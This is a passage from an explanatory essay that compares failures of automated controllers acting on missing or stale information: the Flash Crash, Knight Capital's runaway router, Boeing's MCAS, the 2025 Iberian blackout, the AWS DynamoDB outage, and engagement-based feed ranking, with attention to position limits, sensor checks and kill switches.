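To represent the Waddell & Reed order, Aldrich and colleagues tilted the ordinary agent slightly towards selling. This raised the number of crashes in 100 runs from 0 to 2 when that agent accounted for 80% of the activity, from 53 to 68 at 50%, and from 80 to 92 at 10%. In the simulation, a large seller makes a crash more likely, but the disappearance of ordinary traders matters much more. I would not read the crash rates as estimates for real markets, which don't crash in half of all 17-minute periods, and the high-frequency traders follow trends because the model's rules require it. The simulation works better as a demonstration that the staff's explanation is possible.

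Aldrich and colleagues also found a fault in the price data. Starting at about 2:42:45, some SPY trades appeared in the public feed late and without a label, so old, higher prices alternated with current ones. Gaps of more than 50 cents within a quarter of a second occurred 878 times that day, and at most once on any other day in their sample. The conflicting prices may have led some programs to stop trading. Aldrich and colleagues leave open whether the delays helped cause the crash or resulted from the rush of trading. If they did help cause it, the crash was due less to the information the seller lacked and partly to bad information that reached everybody else.

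The same data cast some doubt on whether the five-second pause in E-mini trading helped. Aldrich and colleagues observed that the market seemed to keep falling for about 15 seconds after trading resumed, and that normal links between futures and shares took several more minutes to return. The pause may have helped, but the later recovery doesn't prove that it did.

Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, put more weight on those links. Arbitrageurs normally let a seller of futures reach buyers in the share market as well. If they stop, the seller has to rely on buyers in the futures market. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence for this breakdown suggestive. According to Aldrich and colleagues, they date its start to about 2:44:27, one minute before the pause. The price had been falling steeply since 2:41, so broken arbitrage could explain why the fall became so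 deep, but not why it started. On this account, the algorithm is still to blame for selling into a falling market, but less so for the final plunge.

Menkveld and Yueshen also had Waddell & Reed's trading data. The market-data firm Nanex had argued that Waddell & Reed never placed orders that would trade immediately, which would make it a much less aggressive seller. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of Waddell & Reed's sell orders were market orders, which do trade immediately.

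In 2015 US authorities named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London. They accused him of *spoofing*, which means creating a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program typically placed sell orders totalling 2,400 contracts a few steps above the market price. Experts for the government argued that such imbalances significantly affected prices. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea does not establish that he caused the crash.

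Aldrich and colleagues tested the connection between orders like Sarao's and price falls on 34 trading days. An extra 2,400 contracts at Sarao's usual price steps was associated with a price fall of at most 0.0135 basis points over the next five seconds, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percent. Prices fell about 500 basis points in the crash. The association was statistically significant only when the sample included 6 May, the day of the crash, and several days in late April and early May had similar imbalances without a crash.

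An average over mostly ordinary days might understate what spoofing does when buyers are scarce. Aldrich and colleagues accept that they can't rule out some programs leaving the market in response to Sarao's orders. But the orders could not have directly sped up the Waddell & Reed algorithm, because its pace depended on trading volume, and orders that never trade don't add to volume. If Sarao contributed to the crash, he did so by weakening the market before the algorithm sold into it.

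None of these accounts shows that the algorithm was blameless, or that it would have caused a crash in a calm market. Most plausibly, it was a major trigger, and a rule that responded to price or waiting orders would have made the fall less likely or less severe, though there is no way to test by how much.

### Two booksellers on Amazon

In a much simpler case from 2011, two narrow pricing rules drove each other's prices up without any crisis. Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, described on his blog how two Amazon sellers were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook, for more than a million dollars each. He tracked the prices and found that about once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's new price.

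Each pricing rule makes sense alone. The first slightly undercuts a competitor. Eisen guessed that the second seller added a markup because it didn't own the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if an order came in. Together, the rules raised the price by about 26.8% per round (0.9983 × 1.270589). At that rate, a $100 book passes a million dollars after 39 rounds. Eisen recorded a peak of $23,698,655.93 before one of the sellers cut its price to about $106.

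The pricing programs had no information about what the book was worth to a reader or whether the competitor's price was a response to their own. As with the selling algorithm, the feedback loop grows without limit when the combined multiplier exceeds 1. The sellers lost little except possible sales, because a listed price has no effect until a buyer accepts it. The Waddell & Reed algorithm, by contrast, completed a trade each time it acted on the market's trading volume.

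### Liquidations at one exchange's prices

Cryptocurrency exchanges run a similar loop. They let customers borrow against deposited assets, called *collateral*. If the collateral is no longer worth enough to cover the debt, a program called a liquidation engine sells it without asking the customer. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions within about a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass.

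Some of these engines reportedly valued certain collateral using only prices on their own exchange. The best-known example is USDe, a token designed to stay close to one dollar. It reportedly fell to about 65 cents on the exchange Binance while remaining near a dollar elsewhere. Guy Young, the founder of Ethena, the company behind the token, said Binance had relied on its own order book rather than on the larger markets where most USDe traded.

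Suppose a customer has deposited 100 such tokens and borrowed $70. The tokens cover the debt at a dollar each but not at 65 cents, so the engine sells them if the price falls that far. Selling on the same exchange pushes the price there down further, and the next customer's collateral may fall short too. Arbitrageurs would normally buy the cheap tokens and sell them elsewhere, but Young said that the exchange was also having trouble with deposits and withdrawals, which would have made this difficult. Much like the futures seller in Menkveld and Yueshen's account, the customer then had only local buyers to rely on.

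A price from another exchange would have shown that the USDe customer's loan was still covered, but it would not have explained or prevented the day's wider losses. Binance said that the worst of USDe's fall came after the broader market had reached its low, and customers who had borrowed against Bitcoin faced falling prices on every exchange.

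## Why did Knight Capital's router keep filling orders already filled?

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's order router kept buying and selling shares for customers whose orders it had already filled, which cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The selling algorithm in the Flash Crash had lacked information about other traders, some of which nobody published, but the router lacked information about Knight's own orders that another of the firm's systems held. The fullest official account of the failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

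### How the router lost count

Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its router, called SMARS, took orders from the firm's other systems and sent them to exchanges, often in pieces. The original order is the *parent* and each piece is a *child*. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the seller with the lowest price has only 100, the router can send a child order for 100 and then more child orders until it has bought the rest.

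An old router feature called Power Peg used a counter to add up the completed trades, or *executions*, for each parent order, and stopped sending child orders once the parent was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still trigger it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program so that another application could use it. The move left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was full, but nobody retested it, and the fault had no effect for seven years.

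In the summer of 2012, Knight was preparing for the New York Stock Exchange's Retail Liquidity Program, a new system for small investors' orders that would open on 1 August. The SEC had approved it only in early July. According to Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (2012), the exchange had already changed its trading rules 35 times that year, and trading firms had to keep updating their systems. That suggests Knight's programmers were under some pressure, though it doesn't show that they rushed this change.

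The programmers meant the new code to replace Power Peg, and they reused Power Peg's *flag*, a yes-or-no marker on an order that selects which code handles the order. Once Power Peg was removed, a "yes" would start only the new code.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician did not copy it to one of the eight servers. No one else checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. (*Software is infrastructure* (2025) also attributes the failure to a deployment script that failed silently, but the SEC mentions no such script.) The eighth server still had Power Peg, and any order with the flag set to "yes" would start it. The staged installation probably gave Knight little chance to notice the mistake, because orders began using the flag only on 1 August.

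### Ten million dollars a minute

Seven servers processed the new orders correctly, but the eighth sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares Knight had already received. The defective code handled 212 parent orders and produced over 4 million executions, for more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

The router made an average of about 19,000 trades for each parent order, at around 100 shares each. A customer who wanted 1,000 shares would have had them after ten such trades, but the router traded an average of about 1.9 million shares per parent order. Across all the orders, it made roughly 1,500 trades a second, and Knight lost about $10 million a minute.

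The surplus left Knight owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion more in shares than it owned and would have to buy them back. Its own trading had also moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume. The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, so in practice most of the router's trades couldn't be undone.

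Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million. Its revenue for the previous quarter had been $289 million, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). Its shares fell 32% on the day of the failure and 63% the next day, and in July 2013 it merged with a competitor, GETCO.

### What people at Knight could see

One part of Knight's order-handling system registered that the parent orders were full, but it did not send this information to SMARS. The excess shares also appeared in a holding account, the 33 Account, where Knight's systems put shares from any execution they could not match to the unfilled part of a parent order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on positions in this account, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading.

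Senior staff saw positions growing in the 33 Account when the market opened. Their monitor, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It produced no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy, so its figures were inaccurate that morning. Because the 33 Account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where these came from.

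There had also been an earlier warning. Between about 8:01 a.m. and 9:30, when the main market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails about other orders in the new program, which had arrived for pre-market trading. The e-mails referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

The router's failure to register filled orders doesn't fully explain why it kept trading for 45 minutes. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reported that some Knight employees and exchange officials noticed the erratic orders within minutes and sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers. Nobody stopped the program for more than half an hour. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, published by the business school INSEAD, attributed this partly to speed,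 which left people little time to intervene. But Knight's staff had time to disconnect the router. They left it connected while they tried to find out what was wrong, and 45 minutes was too short for that.

One of the staff's attempts to fix the problem made it worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and further parent orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. The old version was safe only as long as no order arrived with the flag set, and orders now had it set. Returning to the last working version is normally a sensible response to trouble after an update, but the staff had a narrow model of their own router and the authority to change all eight servers at once, so doing it here spread the fault.

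### Which repair would have been enough?

Four causes came together that morning, and each suggests a different repair.

| Cause | Repair | Probable effect on 1 August |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | Retest Power Peg after moving its counter, and fix it | The old code starts but stops when each order is full |
| Deployment error | Have a second technician check all eight servers | The old code never starts |
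| Missing information | Compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it | The excess shows within seconds |
| Uncapped authority | Block new orders when the 33 Account passes its limit | The old code runs, but the loss stays small |

The SEC thought that either a simple double-check of the installation or monitoring of the e-mails could have averted the event. It said only that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. Any one of several fixes would therefore probably have been enough, so it makes little sense to look for a single cause.

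The bug and the missing information are harder to separate than the table suggests. Moving the counter was a programming mistake that removed the one piece of information Power Peg needed to stop. Restoring that information would have been the same repair as fixing the bug. Knight is therefore a poor example of missing information as a cause separate from faulty code, even though missing information describes well how the fault did its damage.

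A comparison made outside the router would not have relied on the router's own count, so it could have caught duplicate orders from any fault inside SMARS, including one nobody had thought of. But it would have helped only if it could also halt the router, since orders kept going out even though the people watching PMON had evidence of the excess.

A working limit on positions, even a very loose one, would have avoided most of Knight's loss. By Knight's own figures, the unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, and the final loss was about 7% of that. The positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute, so they would have passed $2 million in about a second. At the same rate of loss, a stop at $2 million would have cost Knight about $140,000, a stop at $100 million about $7 million, and a stop at $1 billion about $70 million. These estimates are rough, because the positions probably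 didn't grow evenly, especially after the change to the other seven servers, and some orders already on their way would have gone through after a stop.

This is a strong argument for limiting authority, because a cap on the total position works without diagnosing the fault or tracking which customer's order is full. But the cap requires a prompt, accurate measure of that total, which PMON could not provide under heavy trading. Knight's position limits for its trading groups also did not count orders that it had sent but that had not yet traded.

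The quantity that a limit caps also matters. SMARS had one hard limit, which kept the price on an order within 9.5% of the best price in the market. It did not apply to the 212 parent orders, because they had arrived before the market opened. Even if it had, it would have let through any number of duplicate orders at prices within that range. Similarly, a cap on positions could miss a program that repeatedly buys shares and resells them at a small loss, because it never holds many shares at once.

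An automatic shutdown can also do harm when nothing is wrong. SMARS accounted for at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares, so shutting it down on a false alarm would have left many customers waiting. The SEC doesn't report how close the 33 Account normally came to $2 million, so it is unclear whether Knight could have enforced that exact limit without frequent interruptions. But Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build one.

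### The Market Access Rule

By August 2012 the law already required Knight to have limits of this kind. The SEC had adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) contains the rule, which applies to any broker that can trade directly on an exchange, whether for customers or for itself.

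A broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. Other controls must reject orders that look wrong because of their price or size, or that look like duplicates. These checks must happen before an order reaches the market. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

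The SEC explained the need for the rule with a hypothetical malfunction. A program repeats an order for 300 shares at $20 a thousand times a second, and nobody notices for two minutes. By then it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The rule does not set the size of the threshold. In its *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the SEC's staff left that to the broker's reasonable business judgment, but said that a broker should be prepared to show how its threshold meaningfully limits its exposure.

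Knight was the first firm the SEC charged under the rule. It paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant.

Some engineers thought people were reading too much into the SEC's findings. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), John Allspaw, who worked in web operations, argued that a regulator checks whether a firm followed the rules, which is different from explaining an accident. Listing what Knight could have done doesn't explain why its staff's decisions seemed sensible at the time. For example, the SEC never explains why the technician was confident that all eight servers had the new code. Allspaw also asked whether anyone would have judged Knight's precautions so harshly if it had lost $1,000.

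This objection is convincing about the missed server and the e-mails. Many firms have unread automatic messages and old, untested code, and most of them never lose $460 million. The objection is much less convincing about the cap. A reader replied to Allspaw that, years before the accident, the SEC had prescribed limits at the point where orders enter the market. Allspaw answered, correctly, that words like "appropriate" leave a lot open to interpretation, but Knight had no firm-wide threshold, high or low, that could block orders. The SEC had also published its example of a runaway program 21 months before the accident, so recommending a cap did not require hindsight.

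Allspaw's own evidence also supports the cap. He recalls Nancy Leveson telling an SEC meeting in 2012 that NASA spent $100 million a year maintaining the Space Shuttle's software, and that reviewers still found worrying gaps. If that much care can't remove every fault, a firm needs a way to survive the faults that remain.

*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) found that such protection had become normal at the trading firms it studied between 2017 and 2020. Firms generally had "kill switches" that cancelled all their outstanding orders at once, and they tended to increase the size of a new strategy gradually. The study relies largely on interviews, so it is better evidence of what firms had installed than of how well it worked.

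Knight had reviewed its controls before the accident and concluded that they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, Daniel Hawke, who led its Market Abuse Unit, said that brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and check what would limit the harm.

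The SEC also criticised Knight for responding too narrowly to earlier incidents. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally kept using weekend test data after the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, added a check of the test data to a checklist, and made the system stop offering prices once it had completed a trade. This last change was a hard limit that would have worked whatever had caused the bad prices. Knight applied it to the system that had just failed and did not consider whether its other systems, including SMARS, needed a similar limit.

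## What do industrial controllers do with a partial picture?

Knight Capital's router lost its owner money, but controllers with equally little information also adjust aircraft, hold grid voltages steady and direct internet traffic. Investigators have reconstructed two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Iberian blackout of April 2025 in detail, and Amazon has published an account of its October 2025 outage. In each case, a controller lacked information that was available nearby, sometimes from a sensor already installed.

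### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing made the 737 MAX by putting larger engines on the older 737. The old engines already hung low, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up. When the nose was already high, engine thrust could now push it higher, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre, the control column also became slacker than US rules allowed. Small metal vanes on the wings didn't solve the problem, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes this history.

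MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, with no command from the pilots. It was active only when they were flying by hand with the wing flaps up. The original design let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and Boeing later raised this limit to 2.5. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the new limit allowed much more movement than the original safety assessment had specified (quoted in Anchorage Daily News, 2019).

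Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns, which put extra load on the aircraft, and then extended it to lower speeds (Bellamy, 2019). The early version reportedly needed both a high accelerometer reading and a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing dropped the accelerometer condition for slow flight, where an aircraft can approach a stall without turning hard. The extended version had more than four times the original authority over the stabiliser and one fewer measurement to confirm that it should act.

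The remaining measurement was the angle of attack. Every 737 MAX had two sensors for it, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time and had no way to check whether the reading was right. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back, MCAS stopped, but it could start again afterwards, and it didn't use their corrections to detect a false reading.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off. Mechanics had installed an improperly calibrated replacement sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Much the same happened on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following March. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

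The 2.5-degree limit didn't prevent this because it applied to each push rather than to the total. Knight's router had a similar weakness, because it limited the price of each order but not the number of orders.

Boeing was relying on pilots to recognise a wrong push by MCAS and correct it quickly. But in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed on 30 March 2016, the day Boeing's managers approved the MCAS redesign. Physicians who used MYCIN could make up for what it left out because they knew what it was for, but most MAX pilots didn't know that MCAS existed.

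After the crashes, Boeing gave MCAS more sensor data and reduced its authority. MCAS would compare the two angle-of-attack sensors, according to a company statement quoted in World of Aviation, and it now stays off if they disagree. Boeing also limited it to one nose-down push each time the angle of attack rises, and never more than pilots can overcome by pulling on the control column.

Comparing the sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but MCAS can stay inactive when they disagree because the aircraft can fly without it in nearly all conditions. If both sensors gave the same false reading, perhaps because of ice, the comparison would miss the fault, and the limit on MCAS's authority would still protect the aircraft. Either change alone would probably have prevented both crashes, but they cover different faults.

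### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power within about 90 seconds. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, who published a factual report that October and a final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes it as the first blackout in Europe caused by voltage rising out of control. Large blackouts more often involve too little power or falling voltage.

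To control voltage, engineers have to manage *reactive power*, which *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains for non-specialists. Coils and capacitors connected to an alternating-current grid store energy and return it twice in each cycle. Reactive power is this back-and-forth flow, which does no useful work but affects voltage. By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so each region of a grid needs equipment that can absorb or produce it.

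A power line acts as a coil and a capacitor at once. Roughly, for voltage V, current I and two constants a and b that depend on the line,

net reactive power produced = aV² − bI².

If the current halves, the line absorbs a quarter as much reactive power but produces about the same amount as before. A lightly loaded line therefore raises the voltage.

Most of the controllers in this case were small ones at thousands of wind and solar plants. Each could reduce its plant's output or disconnect the plant without anyone's approval. No single plant had much authority over the grid, but together wind and solar accounted for about 70% of Spain's generation that day.

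Most of these plants ran at a *fixed power factor*, meaning they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they generated. Suppose a plant generates 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If the grid voltage climbs towards a dangerous level, the plant still absorbs 20 units. If its output then falls to 50 megawatts, it absorbs only 10, even though the grid needs it to absorb more. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) confirms that these plants did not adjust their reactive power to the voltage.

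This didn't break any rules. According to a report by Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, a 2014 royal decree set up the arrangement, which relied on conventional power stations to respond to voltage instead.

Protective equipment at the plants measured voltage but used it only to determine when to disconnect. This makes sense for a plant's owner, because excessive voltage can destroy equipment. The protective equipment did not track how much reactive power the plant was absorbing for the rest of the grid, or how close other plants were to disconnecting.

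The trouble began with two bouts of oscillation in the half hour before the blackout. Operators calmed them by reconnecting power lines, reducing exports to France and switching off some *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power. Each step also raised the voltage. The voltage was still within limits at 12:32, when large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts and absorbed correspondingly less reactive power.

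At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts were lost at 12:33:16, and 928 more within the next two seconds. Each loss removed a plant that had been absorbing reactive power and reduced the power flowing through the lines. Both effects raised the voltage, which caused more plants to disconnect.

Some of these disconnections were not justified even as protection for the plant. Bialek points out that transmission voltages in Spain stayed below the permitted maximum of 435 kilovolts until 12:33:18. By then, some 2,000 megawatts had already disconnected. Some owners had set their protection to disconnect plants at a lower voltage than the rules allowed. Correct settings would have helped but still left little margin. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the rules allowed the grid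 to reach 435 kilovolts for short periods and required some plants to stay connected only up to that voltage.

Two other automatic systems then acted on the wrong kind of information. As the grid lost generation, its frequency fell, and emergency equipment cut off customers to bring demand back in line with supply. That is the right response to a power shortage, but the equipment could not take voltage into account, and cutting off customers raised the voltage further. The investigators found that blocking this response would not have saved the grid. Meanwhile, a direct-current link that operators had switched to constant power kept exporting electricity to France until 12:33:24, although Spain was by then badly short of it.

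In Portugal, wind and solar plants above one megawatt help to control voltage, and no generation disconnected there until the surge from Spain arrived. Bialek considers conditions in the two countries similar. But Portugal also keeps its main grid below 420 kilovolts, so the plants' behaviour may not explain the whole difference.

The obvious fix is to make plants absorb more reactive power when the voltage rises, which Spain began authorising in October 2025. Plants can do this using the voltage at their own connection, without a model of the national grid. A thermostat uses the same kind of feedback to compensate for an open window without detecting the window itself.

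The panel also recommended that solar panels stay connected through short voltage peaks, which reduces their authority to disconnect, but it wanted grid operators to give machines more authority by automating their shunt reactors. At 12:32 about 42% of Spain's reactor capacity was disconnected, and staff didn't have time to switch it on by hand. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly. Requiring a person to approve each action made the Spanish grid less safe in this case, because the other machines were already acting faster than people could.

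### The Amazon Web Services outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. For nearly three hours from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, customers could not make new connections to its DynamoDB database service in the Northern Virginia region. Other AWS services there depended on DynamoDB, and some stayed unreliable until the next afternoon. The company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the main account of the cause, reports that automation applied an outdated plan to live address records.

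A computer finds a service such as DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), whose records match names to addresses. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of these records for DynamoDB and changes them constantly as machines join, leave or break down. One program, the Planner, produces plans that list the machines each name should lead to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the service survives if one copy fails. An Enactor could replace or delete the addresses of the entire regional service without approval.

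An Enactor checked only once, before it started applying a plan, that the plan was newer than the last one applied. On 19 October, one Enactor passed this check and then ran into unusual delays. The table shows what happened next, using invented plan numbers.

| Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Live addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 10 is newer than plan 9 | | Plan 9 |
| Keeps retrying | Applies plan 50 | Plan 50 |
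| Applies plan 10 to the main address | Starts deleting very old plans | Plan 10 |
| | Deletes plan 10 | None |

The deletion removed every address for the regional service. It also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand. They identified the problem 50 minutes after it began and had restored all the records by 2:25 a.m.

The slow Enactor checked the right fact and got the right answer, but its information was *stale* by the time it acted. Information is *absent* when a system has no variable for it. The reactive power setting at a Spanish solar plant had no variable for voltage, so updating its other readings more often would have made no difference. The Enactor had the variable it needed and should have checked it again just before writing.

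The clean-up process seems to have lacked information about which plan was in use. According to AWS, it deleted plan 10 because the plan was many generations old. Plans that old are normally out of use, but this one was live. Checking whether the plan was live would have prevented the deletion, though customers would still have used outdated addresses until an Enactor applied a newer plan.

MCAS acted on a reading that was false, rather than missing or old. A safeguard against missing data may not help with this problem. During the outage, part of AWS's customer support system failed in a similar way. AWS had designed its support site to bypass an account database if the database didn't respond, but the database responded with invalid information, and the site locked out legitimate users.

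A common defence against stale knowledge is to make it expire. AWS did this with the physical servers on which customers run their programs. A management system had to check each server every few minutes to keep a *lease* on it, and it would not start new customer machines on a server whose lease had run out. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases began to expire during the outage even though the servers were working. When DynamoDB returned, the system had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out, and it queued them again. It made no progress until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of it. They had renewed all the leases by 5:28 a.m., three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

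Later that morning, another safeguard removed working equipment. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across many machines, automatically take machines out of service when they fail health checks. Some new machines failed only because their network settings had not yet arrived. They then alternated between passing and failing, and the extra work slowed the checks, so the system took still more capacity out of service. As with the Spanish power plants, removing a unit that looks faulty is usually sensible, but the remaining units have to carry its load.

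Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by disabling the automatic removal, which brought all the healthy machines back. AWS has since announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The limit doesn't depend on telling a broken machine from one that is waiting for its settings. For the address records, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the timing fault and add protection against incorrect plans before turning the automation back on. AWS could manage without the automation for a while, but there are too many records to update to do so permanently.

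### Did the engineers already know?

Someone might object that these are ordinary design faults, and that blaming the controller's limited information is misleading because the people responsible had the missing facts and failed to build them in. Boeing's engineers knew that the MAX had two sensors. Spanish officials wrote the rule that made solar plants ignore voltage. Amazon's programmers included a check because they knew that plans could arrive out of order.

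This is true of Amazon's slow Enactor. The check was supposed to stop an old plan from replacing a newer one, and it didn't, so the failure was plainly a bug.

At Boeing, different people knew different things about MCAS. The House committee found that the MAX's chief project engineer approved the system without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Boeing never told the FAA about the test pilot's ten-second response. Its formal hazard analysis rated a mistaken activation in normal flight as "Major", a rating that did not require more rigorous analysis, according to the Indonesian investigators quoted by AirInsight. Boeing's staff collectively had enough information to see the danger, but there is little sign that anyone put it together and then accepted the risk.

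That excuse became much weaker after the first crash. An FAA analysis then projected more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's roughly 45-year life if MCAS was not changed, according to Good Morning America. Airlines kept flying the MAX until the second crash.

Spain's engineers knew a lot about the general danger. The research institute EPRI notes that the grid had a history of excessive voltage and of plants disconnecting because of it. Bialek said in a 2026 presentation that the rise in voltage "was NOT unexpected". Red Eléctrica calculated each day how many conventional power stations it needed to make up for the renewable plants' fixed behaviour.

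It didn't know how well this was working at any given moment. Several of the conventional stations absorbed less than 75% of the reactive power it had asked for, and pv magazine reports that operators had no real-time display of the shortfall. They also couldn't observe most rooftop solar panels, many of which switched off as the voltage rose. Even after nearly a year of work, the panel could not explain most of the plant disconnections in the last second before the final collapse. Nobody could have given a controller this information on the day.

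So the objection is only partly true of Boeing and Spain, and where it is true, it explains a different part of the failure. Boeing's design decisions explain why MCAS had only one sensor reading, and that explains why it kept pushing the nose down. An investigator needs both explanations, because adding a second sensor input fixes MCAS but doesn't explain how the design passed its reviews.

The objection matters more for deciding what else to repair, because if people already have the missing fact, a reason to act on it may be more useful than further research or better sensors. Spanish power stations faced no penalty for failing to absorb the reactive power that Red Eléctrica requested. According to a Boeing employee's record of a 2013 meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". Closer FAA scrutiny could have exposed the system's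 reliance on one sensor, but Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid that scrutiny.

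## What does engagement-based ranking miss?

The flight software on the 737 MAX and the controls at Spanish solar plants each didn't use a measurement that was available nearby. A *ranker*, the program that orders posts in a social media feed, is harder to judge because it uses thousands of measurements but leaves out how reading a post affects the reader. It can do little more than add, hide and rearrange posts, but it does this for every user of the platform without anyone approving the result, and it can't take back a post that someone has already read.

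### Predict, multiply, add

Most large platforms use *engagement-based ranking*, which favours the posts a user is most likely to react to. In March 2023 Twitter (now X) released much of its ranking code and separately published the formula that combines the predicted reactions. No major platform had done so before, according to *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

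Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the steps. The system first gathered about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed, and a simple model discarded the least promising. A neural network then used several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past reactions to estimate the probability of each kind of reaction. Finally, the system multiplied each probability p by a weight w and added up the results:

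score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

A like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet (passing the post on to one's own followers) 1.0, and a reply 13.5. The example below compares two posts, assuming these readers could only like or reply.

| Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.005 | 0.1175 |
| 3% | 3% | 0.5 × 0.03 + 13.5 × 0.03 | 0.42 |

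The second post ranks far higher, although readers are less than a third as likely to like it. Raising the probability of a reply by one percentage point has the same effect on a post's score as raising the probability of a like by 27 points.

A friendly reply and an angry one add the same amount to the score. A post congratulating a nurse on her retirement and a post insulting nurses could therefore rank equally if both drew the same number of replies. Twitter's formula partly corrected for this by also predicting negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested in this tweet", which Narayanan points out had a high weight. But this feedback only comes from readers who use the button, so if someone writes a furious reply and scrolls on, the reply counts in the post's favour.

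X has since changed the model and the weights but kept the method. X describes its 2026 ranker as a model based on Grok, its language model, that predicts reactions and combines the predictions into a weighted score. Li and Gao report that X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in August 2026. If a like still counts for 0.5, the two posts would now score 0.075 and 0.165, and their order would stay the same.

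Li and Gao object more to the ranker adding its engagement predictions together than to the weights it gives them. Enough predicted likes and retweets can make up for a lack of replies and quotations, which Li and Gao regard as more thoughtful. They compared posts about the 2024 US election that had the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the engagement for posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46.4% for posts linking to high-credibility ones.

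They then rebuilt the ranker and simulated how posts would spread. Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility sources relative to others, and sometimes increased it. Holding a post back until the ranker predicted enough replies and quotations worked better. But this is only a simulation, and the remedy only makes sense if replies are a sign of thought, when a post that starts an angry argument would also pass the test easily.

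### How a ranking changes what it measures

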